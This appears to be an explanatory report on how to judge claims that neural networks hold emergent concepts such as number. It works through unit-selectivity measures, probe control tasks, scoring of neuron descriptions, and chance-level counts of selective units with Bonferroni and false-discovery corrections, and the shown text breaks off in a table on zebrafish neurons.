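# What evidence shows that a neural network has an emergent concept: standards of proof and common errors in selectivity analysis

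## What does it mean to say that a network has an emergent concept?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It has an emergent concept if it seems to represent that concept without having been trained on labels for it. Researchers often report finding such concepts. For example, a network that learned only to name the objects in photographs contains elements that respond to the number of things in a picture, to faces, or, according to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, to emotions.

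The evidence is usually either that some elements of the network respond selectively to the concept, or that a small classifier can predict the concept from the network's internal values. Both kinds of evidence are easy to obtain and easy to over-interpret. Numerosity, the number of items in an image, is a good running example, partly because anyone can generate pictures of dots and control every detail of them, and because researchers have argued about it since Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported that an object-recognition network had a number sense.

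### Units, layers and training

A network is made of units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that just replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number, called the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The network's architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each has, and which units feed into which.

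The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many millions of times. Nobody decides what a particular unit should respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it learned.

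An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights still produces different activations for different images. Adding white dots to a black picture will raise the activation of a first-layer unit whose weights happen to be mostly positive and lower the activation of one whose weights are mostly negative. So a network can respond to the number of dots before it has learned anything.

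### What "emergent" adds to "encodes"

A network encodes number if its activations carry information about number. Calling the concept "emergent" adds a claim about where that information came from. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) calls a representation emergent if the training task did not force the network to form it. A network trained to rate the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment, so finding that representation is unsurprising. The paper's example of an emergent representation comes from a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in that network tracked whether the review was favourable.

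Li and colleagues add a separate condition, which they call "learned". If an equally simple rule could read the concept directly from the input, the concept can't be credited to the network. They also distinguish their use of "emergent" from a common one in writing about language models, where it describes an ability that appears suddenly during training.

The literature on number uses its terms more loosely. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of the image network AlexNet and still found units tuned to number. "Spontaneous" here means that the units were there without any learning, whereas in the 2019 study it meant that learning to recognise objects had produced them. If the shuffled network is a fair comparison, the units are evidence about the architecture and the dot pictures more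 than about what a network learns from object recognition.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different instances or contexts. For example, four dots, four triangles and four apples share the concept of four. A network unit that responds to four large dots but not to four small ones carries some information, but it is hard to describe that information as number.

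### Five claims of rising strength

"The network has a number sense" can therefore mean at least five things, each asserting more than the one before it.

1. Response: some units respond differently to different numbers.
2. Readability: number can be read from the activations, so that a simple rule, given the activations for a new image, predicts how many items the image shows.
3. Gain: the rule does better than the input and the architecture alone would allow, that is, better than the same kind of rule applied to raw pixels or to an untrained network.
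4. Invariance: the response to number holds when everything else about the picture changes, such as the size, spacing, shape and total area of the items.
5. Use: the network uses the information, so that changing what the activations carry about number changes the network's output to match.

A paper's title often doesn't make clear which of these is meant. Barez and colleagues include use in their definition of a "feature", which is a pattern in the activations that must both predict a concept and causally affect it. Many reports of selective units show only that the units respond to a concept. Showing even that requires some statistics, because activations vary from image to image for many reasons.

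### Four statistical terms and a dead salmon

Suppose a researcher records one unit's activation while showing the network 50 images of four dots and 50 images of eight dots. The average activation is 1.0 for four dots and 1.3 for eight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the unit actually responded alike to both numbers. In a standard test, it is about 0.003. The researcher sets a significance threshold in advance and calls the difference real if the p-value falls below it. With a threshold of 0.01, this unit passes, but so will one in every hundred units that respond alike to both numbers. The effect size measures how large the difference is relative to the scatter. Here it is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6 standard deviations. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size.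 For an effect of 0.6, it is about 65% with 50 images of each number and about 9% with ten. A researcher who used ten images would therefore miss about nine out of ten such units, and would be wrong to conclude that they did not exist.

A small p-value does not imply a large effect. With 20,000 images of each number, a difference of 0.02 in a unit's mean activation, an effect size of 0.04, yields a p-value below 0.0001. Someone using that unit's activation to tell four dots from eight would be right about 51% of the time.

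The other error is to run many tests without correcting for their number. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner records a signal from each of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the researchers tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, at a threshold of 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance alone, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. The analysis had no correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The researchers then tried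 two standard corrections. One limits the probability of getting any false positives, and the other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all results declared significant. No voxel passed under either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%. In the journal version of the study, they also found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies from one journal's 2008 volume reported no correction.

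The same mistake is easy to make with a network layer that has tens of thousands of units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected search found activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, which the paper treats as the easy case. Results that are large compared with chance but no larger than those from a random network are harder to deal with, and no correction for multiple tests will catch them.

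### Why evidence for one claim does not establish the next

The unit with the effect size of 0.04 does respond to number, but its response is almost no help in telling how many dots there are. Conversely, many weakly responsive units can together give a good reading of the number even when none of them would pass a test alone. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn against assuming that a striking single unit is responsible for some well-defined part of what the network does, or that its behaviour is typical of the network. Units also tend to respond strongly to several unrelated things, so "the unit for four" may equally be a unit for something the researchers never tested.

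Readability without gain is easy to produce. If all the dots in a picture are white and the same size, the picture's total brightness gives their number, so a rule that adds up pixels can count them without any network. Li and colleagues point out that, in language, simple statistics of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of geography and social relations, so finding geography inside a language model does not yet show that the model learned it. In the random BERT, the architecture passes along what the input held. Hostile and friendly reviews use different words, and random weights scramble those words without erasing the difference. Showing gain requires a comparison, which sometimes favours training. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that, for photographs of real scenes, trained AlexNet carries number in the joint activity of groups of units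 in a way that the untrained version does not.

What a network gains from training may still be tied to one kind of image. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) trained a network directly on number, using 9,600 labelled images of 1 to 30 items. Because the labels were the numbers themselves, this is not a test of an emergent concept, but it is a favourable case for learning number. The network was right 95.6% of the time on new images made the same way. When Zhang and Wu let item size vary by 50% more than in training, without changing the number of items, accuracy fell to 64.2%. It stayed high for up to four items and dropped for larger numbers. If a network trained explicitly on number still depends this much on item size, we should not assume that a number concept learned as a by-product of object recognition depends on it less.

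Readers most often overlook the last gap, between carrying information and using it. Li and colleagues point out that a layer may hold the concept in one part of its activations while everything downstream uses another part. Something close to this happens in vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, showed four such models pictures of one to nine objects and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations. Some probes learned to predict the true count and others the model's own answer. Detectors built from these signals identified wrong answers almost perfectly for two of the models and less well for the other two. So the correct count could often be decoded from the activations when the model gave a wrong answer.

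El-Shangiti and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction their probe had found. Accuracy rose on all four of their synthetic image sets, whereas random pushes lowered it. This is limited causal evidence, because they computed each push from the correct answer. The experiment shows that pushing along this direction can change the output, but not how much the model relies on the direction without intervention.

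Recovering a correct total with a probe doesn't show that a network has a concept of number if the researchers do the counting. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. Above 49 its answers were never right, but the researchers could still recover the correct total up to 120 by using a probe to decide whether each of the board's 361 points held a black stone, then adding up the results. The probe shows that the position of every stone is readable, but a photograph of the board contains that information too. Better evidence for a sense of quantity comes from a different test, in which the same model judged whether a picture and a string of characters matched in number. It was right more than 70% of the time for most of the range from 50 to 99.

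Evidence that a network uses certain units does not establish the weaker claims either. If silencing some units ruins a network's counting, the network relied on those units, but they may have encoded total area, which rises with number in most pictures. A separate experiment is needed to show that their response to number is invariant to changes in area.

### Two meanings of "selectivity"

Papers on this subject use "selectivity" for two unrelated quantities. In work on single units, which borrows from neuroscience, selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one category or value than to others. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the sense used in work on probes, where selectivity describes the probe together with the activations it reads.

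Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a successful probe reveals something in the network or has learned the task on its own. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. They also made a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received one of the same 45 tags at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible one was much better at memorising random tags.

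A linear probe may show a large difference on a layer where no single unit prefers anything in particular, so this report uses separate terms for the two quantities. It calls a unit's preference "unit selectivity" and Hewitt and Liang's difference the "control-task gap".

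## How is a unit's selectivity measured, and what do the measures miss?

A selectivity measure summarizes a unit's responses to thousands of inputs as a single number. Several measures are in common use, and the same unit can score near the maximum on one and near zero on another. Most of them come from work on object recognition, where the categories are classes such as "school bus", but they apply equally well when the categories are numbers of dots.

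### Comparing averages

The simplest measures compare a unit's average activation for different classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, use the class selectivity index, which earlier researchers took from neuroscience:

index = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 1.0 for butterfly images and 0.1 for all other images has an index of (1.0 − 0.1) / (1.0 + 0.1), or about 0.82.

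Because the index uses only means, it ignores how the responses are spread within a class. A unit that is off for every image except one picture of a butterfly gets the maximum score of 1. The index also changes when a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to all of the example unit's activations would lower its index to 0.29, although the unit would separate butterflies from other images just as well.

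Leavitt and Morcos also acknowledge that the index gives a low score to a unit with some information about many classes. This matters a great deal for number. If a unit's activation rises in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 for one dot to 0.9 for nine, its activation identifies the exact number, yet its index is only 0.33. Nasr and colleagues chose their number units with a significance test, the analysis of variance, rather than an index.

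### Hits, false alarms and rare classes

Calling a unit a butterfly detector implies that someone could use it to detect butterflies. To test this, a researcher sets an activation threshold and classifies every image that pushes the unit above that threshold as a butterfly. The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of butterfly images above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of other images above it. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show butterflies.

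Suppose a unit's activation passes the threshold on 80% of the butterfly images and 2% of the others. With 50 butterfly images and 49,950 others, that gives 40 hits and 999 false alarms. Precision is only 40 / 1,039, or 3.8%, even though the two rates seem good. When the activation passes the threshold, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the image does not show a butterfly.

Precision is low because the base rate is low, with only one image in a thousand showing a butterfly. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, precision would be much higher in an experiment with fewer classes. In the 1,000-class experiment, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08% for half the images above the threshold to be butterflies.

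Hit and false-alarm rates also change with the threshold, so researchers often use summaries that depend on it less. One is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The example unit's d-prime is 0.84 − (−2.05), or 2.9. If the unit's activations for butterflies and for other images follow bell curves of equal width, d-prime is the same at every threshold and equals the effect size.

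The other common summary is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest activation to the lowest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen butterfly image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen non-butterfly image, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With the same bell curves, the example unit's AUC is 0.98.

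Finally, the overlap score, or intersection over union, divides the hits by the number of images that show a butterfly, pass the threshold, or both. The table shows all these measures for the same unit as the number of classes changes, with 50 images per class.

| | 2 classes | 30 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1 | 29 | 999 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
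| d-prime | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 98% | 58% | 3.8% |
| Overlap | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The index, d-prime and AUC are therefore easier to compare between experiments, but they do not show that nearly everything above the threshold is a false alarm.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied the overlap score to pixels instead of whole images. It studied convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Researchers usually count one filter as one unit, and its response to an image is a map with an activation for each location.

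Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image, marked the region above that threshold, and computed its overlap with the region marked for each concept by dividing the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04.

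That is a low bar, because a unit's region and a concept's region of the same size have an overlap of 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their pixels. But the fixed threshold can also make high scores impossible. If a unit's region covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10%, the overlap can't exceed 0.05, even when the unit's region lies entirely within the concept's. The score therefore depends partly on whether the two regions are similar in size. It also depends on which concepts people have labelled, because a unit that matches an unlabelled concept will score badly.

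Changing the 0.04 cut-off changed how many detectors Bau and colleagues found, but not how the networks ranked. This makes the method more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular unit detects buses. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of units exceeded 0.04 for any concept.

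### Several measures on the same units

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, wanted to know whether studies disagreed about selective units because they had used different measures. They gave AlexNet 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly and recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. For each unit they computed:

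- the class selectivity index;
- precision among the 60 images that activated the unit most, which Zhou and colleagues had used in 2015 to identify "object detectors", with a cut-off of 0.75;
- the hit rate at a threshold strict enough to exclude every image of another class, and at one that allowed 5% of the images above it to be wrong;
- maximum informedness, the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold.

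They also looked for units that responded more to every image of one class than to any other image, and found none.

The measures gave very different results. Of the 2,239 units analysed in layer fc7, 1,487 had an index above 0.9 but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with maximum informedness. One unit had an index of 0.94, although only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from its best class. The highest hit rate without any false alarms was 8%, for a unit whose best class was Monarch butterflies and whose precision was 0.97.

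A high index often did not identify a preferred class. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. Across fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. Gale and colleagues attribute this to units that have zero activation for most images, so that a few strong responses can give several unrelated classes a high index.

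They looked closely at another Monarch butterfly unit, with a precision of 0.98 and an index of 0.92. Only 59 of the 1,241 butterfly images were among its 60 strongest. This alone is no mark against the unit, since even a perfect detector could have placed only 60 there. More telling is that butterfly images were scattered over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, informedness was 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not butterflies. (Gale and colleagues call this percentage the false-alarm rate. In the terms used here it is one minus precision.)

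Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this depends partly on what a detector has to do. Butterflies made up 0.17% of the images, so even a unit that separates them well from other images will produce mostly false alarms. Such a unit carries a lot of information about butterflies, but its activation is poor evidence that a particular image shows one.

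They also tested 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 images of which 300 showed buses. In one network, the unit with the highest overlap score for buses had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. The best of the 49 units had 58. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, because each photograph has only one, and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. But that is unlikely to explain a unit with no labelled buses among its top 100 images.

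### Why the strongest inputs mislead

A common way to interpret a unit is to look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. In the AlexNet study, the 60 images that activated a unit most were less than 0.01% of the total. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from such images. They switched off the units of the image network ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of the average unit's total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5%.

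Images that activate a unit less strongly may show something quite different from its top images. One ResNet-50 unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the top images would miss the animals and call it a snow unit.

Generating an ideal input for the unit instead doesn't solve the problem. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example in which a unit responds to images of random noise, like television static. An algorithm that searches for the best input could produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit in practice. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where any example lies in the full distribution of responses.

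A unit can appear to represent entirely different concepts depending on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual units in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among Quora questions, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked like good evidence for a concept, but the three concepts were unrelated.

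This unit was not unusual. The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections of text, without saying whether they were a unit's strongest examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and 14% of the random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units in the layer, and annotators found patterns in 82% of those.

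Bolukbasi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences about similar things, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster lies at the far end in each. Annotators are good at seeing patterns, so they find one in each cluster. Some relationships did hold across collections. In any one collection, about a quarter of word-unit pairings showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings did so in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

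The result for random directions seems to conflict with an experiment by Bau and colleagues. When they replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of those units, which carried exactly the same information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Image networks may differ from BERT in this respect, but the tests also differed. Bau and colleagues counted a concept only if its labelled pixels overlapped with the unit's responses across the whole dataset, whereas the annotators in the BERT study could name anything that ten sentences shared. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special.

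One remedy is to report the uncertainty about a unit's concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the identification on many resampled versions of the test data and produces a set of candidate concepts for each unit, with a guarantee on the probability that the set includes the right one. Resampling the Quora data alone would not have exposed the problem with unit 221, though, because every resample would still contain only Quora questions.

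### Testing the scores themselves

A description of a unit can be too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs, or too narrow, such as "black cats" for a unit that responds to all cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions can detect these errors.

They started with units and the labels that best described them. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random inputs, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units, both among real units in vision and language models and among simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

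Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and hit rate), and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision among the strongest inputs failed the extra-labels test completely. It never fell, because a broader description still fits all the inputs that a narrower one fits. The hit rate failed the missing-labels test for the opposite reason. (Oikarinen and colleagues call these measures "recall" and "precision" respectively, because they treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict.) The difference between mean activations, the numerator of the class selectivity index, also failed the missing-labels test.

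AUC failed too, mostly because of rare concepts. If a unit responds perfectly to a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, and 25 of the 50 labels are deleted, its responses to those 25 images count as errors. But it still correctly rejects the 49,950 images without the concept, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, while overlap falls from 1 to 0.5.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, and they don't sharply separate good measures from bad ones. Oikarinen and colleagues separately took units with known concepts, such as output units trained to recognise a class, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, overlap 0.81, precision among the strongest inputs 0.67, and the hit rate, which had failed the tests, 0.80. The choice of test inputs mattered as much as the formula. When half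 the inputs came from the unit's strongest responses, a common way to save money, correlation dropped to 0.66.

Scoring a description on all inputs is expensive if people have to label them, and labeling mistakes cause another base-rate problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured a 13% error rate among online raters. At that rate, a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images would get about 6,500 wrong "yes" labels and 44 correct ones. They address this by showing raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most, and by combining several ratings in a way that accounts for the concept's rarity. They estimate that this reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

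### Descriptions that language models write and score

Researchers now often use one language model to write the descriptions and another to score them, usually for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In simulation scoring, the scoring model predicts a feature's activations from its description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses this method for individual units, on text held back for testing. In detection scoring, the scoring model uses the description to classify which texts activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the model is given texts with some words marked and classifies whether the marked words fit the description.

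van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how much these scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as which examples the describing model happens to see. For simulation scores on one small language model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. With simulation or detection, the ten best-described features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

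Some scores can be high even when the description is not used. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. The software that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 words in texts that activated the feature and 3.6 in texts that did not. A rule that used the number of marks in the non-activating texts, but not the description, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. A rule that was not given this number reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

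This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. Chen tested one of them with the cue removed, and its score hardly changed. Chen also did not find that such cues change which features rank highest. But a score of 0.84 can't count as evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description does better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule alongside every score, and checking that the score collapses when the descriptions are shuffled among features. In one simulation test without the cues, the average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

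Even an accurate description may not single out a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that the ten most common descriptions in one set covered 38.9% of the described features. Detection scoring tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, so two features that share a description and are active on the same test texts will get the same score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that detection and fuzzing penalise descriptions that are too narrow but give high scores to ones that are slightly too broad.

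Harder counterexamples help with both problems. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write prompts that should activate a feature and near misses that should not, then reports the share of each for which the feature behaves as predicted. These shares are a hit rate and one minus a false-alarm rate, with false alarms measured on the inputs most likely to cause them. For a unit that supposedly responds to four items, good near misses would be pictures of three or five items, and pictures of other numbers of items that cover the same total area as the four.

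## How many selective units would chance alone produce?

When researchers test every unit in a layer, the number that pass means little unless we know how many would pass by chance. The best-known count of number-selective units comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose paper includes enough detail to calculate how many chance alone would produce.

### The 2019 study

Nasr and colleagues built a convolutional network and trained it on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The network correctly named the main object in 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

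The researchers then removed the part that outputs categories and showed the rest of the network pictures of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, 16 numbers in all. The pictures came in three sets. In the standard set, all the dots had about the same radius. In the first control set, the total dot area and the average distance between dots were the same for every number. In the second, the items had various shapes, and for numbers above four the outline around the whole group was always a pentagon of the same circumference. Each set had seven images for each number, which made 336 images in total.

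The last remaining layer had 37,632 units. Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) found a significant effect of number (p < 0.01), but no significant effect of stimulus set or interaction between the two. This rule selected 3,601 units, or 9.6%.

A unit's tuning curve is its average activation for each number, and its preferred number is the one at the peak. The selective units' activations fell as the number moved away from the preferred one, much as they do for neurons in monkeys. Units most often preferred small numbers, with 1,110 preferring one dot and 19 preferring 22. However, these curves come from the same images used to select the units, which guarantees some appearance of tuning.

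Finally, the researchers trained a small second network to judge, from the activations of the selective units, whether two pictures showed the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, against 50% by chance, and made more mistakes when the two numbers were close. Units that had passed only by luck would be useless on new pictures, so this is some evidence that many of the 3,601 units did not pass by luck alone.

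### How the ANOVA works

The ANOVA starts from 48 groups of seven images, one for each combination of number and stimulus set. For each unit, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the variance of the seven activations within each group, and average it over the groups. This is the scatter between images of the same kind.
2. Average the activations over the 21 images of each number, compute the variance of the 16 averages, and multiply it by 21. If number makes no difference, the result should be about as large as the scatter, because an average of 21 images has only 1/21 of the variance of a single image.
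3. Divide the second result by the first. This ratio, called F, is about 1 for a unit that does not respond to number. In this design, p falls below 0.01 when F exceeds about 2.1.
4. Do the same for the three stimulus sets, where F has to exceed about 4.7, and for the interaction, where it has to exceed about 1.8. An interaction means that the effect of number differs between the sets. For example, a unit's activation might rise with number only in the standard set, where more dots also cover more area.

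If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, the 16 averages of a unit whose responses don't depend on number will have a standard deviation of about 0.22. A unit passes the number test if the standard deviation of its averages is above 0.32.

The network is deterministic, so all the scatter in its activations comes from differences between pictures. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) had to add random noise to the activations to create scatter, because all pictures of zero dots are identical.

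### The expected number

If no unit responded to number, to stimulus set or to any combination of them, each unit would have a 0.01 probability of passing the number test and a 0.99 probability of passing each of the other two conditions. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0098, or about 370 of the 37,632 units. The study found 3,601, almost ten times as many, so multiple comparisons alone do not explain the result, although about one in ten of the selected units could be a false positive.

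This estimate does not appear in the paper, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The p-values are accurate. Strictly, this requires the scatter to follow a bell curve and to be equally large in all 48 groups. Neither is likely to hold exactly, since activations can't fall below zero and many units are off for most images. But to account for 3,601 units, the real false-positive rate would have to be about 10% instead of 1%.
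- The three tests are independent of each other, which is nearly true when all the groups are the same size.
- The threshold for the other two conditions is also 0.01. If it were 0.05, the expected number would be 340.
- No unit responds to stimulus set. Units that do will mostly fail the rule, which makes the true number of false positives smaller.

The estimate holds even if the units are not independent, because an expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities. It also doesn't depend on the number of images. Nasr and Nieder applied the same rule to 600 pictures of zero to four dots and selected 3,939 units, when about 370 would again be expected by chance. They selected even more before the network was trained, so an excess over chance doesn't show that training produced the units.

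### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01 / 37,632, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of any false positive is then at most 1%, even if the units' responses are correlated. But the F statistic for number must now exceed about 4.4 instead of 2.1, so many units with a real but modest response will fail the test. This strictness is sensible if the claim is about one particular unit. If the claim is that many units respond to number, a few false positives do little harm, and it makes more sense to limit the proportion of false positives among the units that pass.

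The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The researcher chooses an acceptable rate, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and gives each one a limit equal to that rate times its rank divided by the number of tests. The procedure selects the unit with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every unit that has a smaller p-value. The table shows an example with ten made-up units and a rate of 0.05.

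| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.170 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | no | no |

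The procedure selects five units, including the third, whose p-value is slightly above its own limit. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would select six, and Bonferroni would select two. The procedure works because ten tests at a threshold of 0.024 would produce at most 0.24 false positives on average, which is 4.8% of the five selected units.

The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions of a study, so the share of false discoveries in any one list may be higher. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common forms of positive dependence. A version that allows any kind of dependence would divide the chosen rate by about 11 for 37,632 tests.

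### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume that the responses follow a particular distribution. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images, recomputes F, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which F is at least as large as it was with the real labels.

In *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish*, Luu, Nadtochiy and colleagues (2024) used this test on living neurons. They showed each larva one to five dots, 48 times for each number, while a microscope recorded nearly all the neurons in its brain. They compared each neuron's F with its values in 10,000 shuffles. Their rule was much like the one for the network. It required an effect of number at the 0.01 level, no significant effect of the dots' size and spacing, and no interaction.

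A permutation test makes each p-value more trustworthy, but it does not correct for the number of neurons tested. Luu and colleagues corrected some of their comparisons between age groups, but they describe no correction for testing thousands of neurons. If the threshold was 0.01 throughout, the same calculation as before gives the expected number of false positives per larva.

| Age | Active neurons | Number-selective | Expected by chance | Chance share |
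|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 14,000 | 1,300 | 137 | 11% |
| 5 days | 17,000 | 800 | 167 | 21% |
| 7 days | 17,000 | 550 | 167 | 30% |

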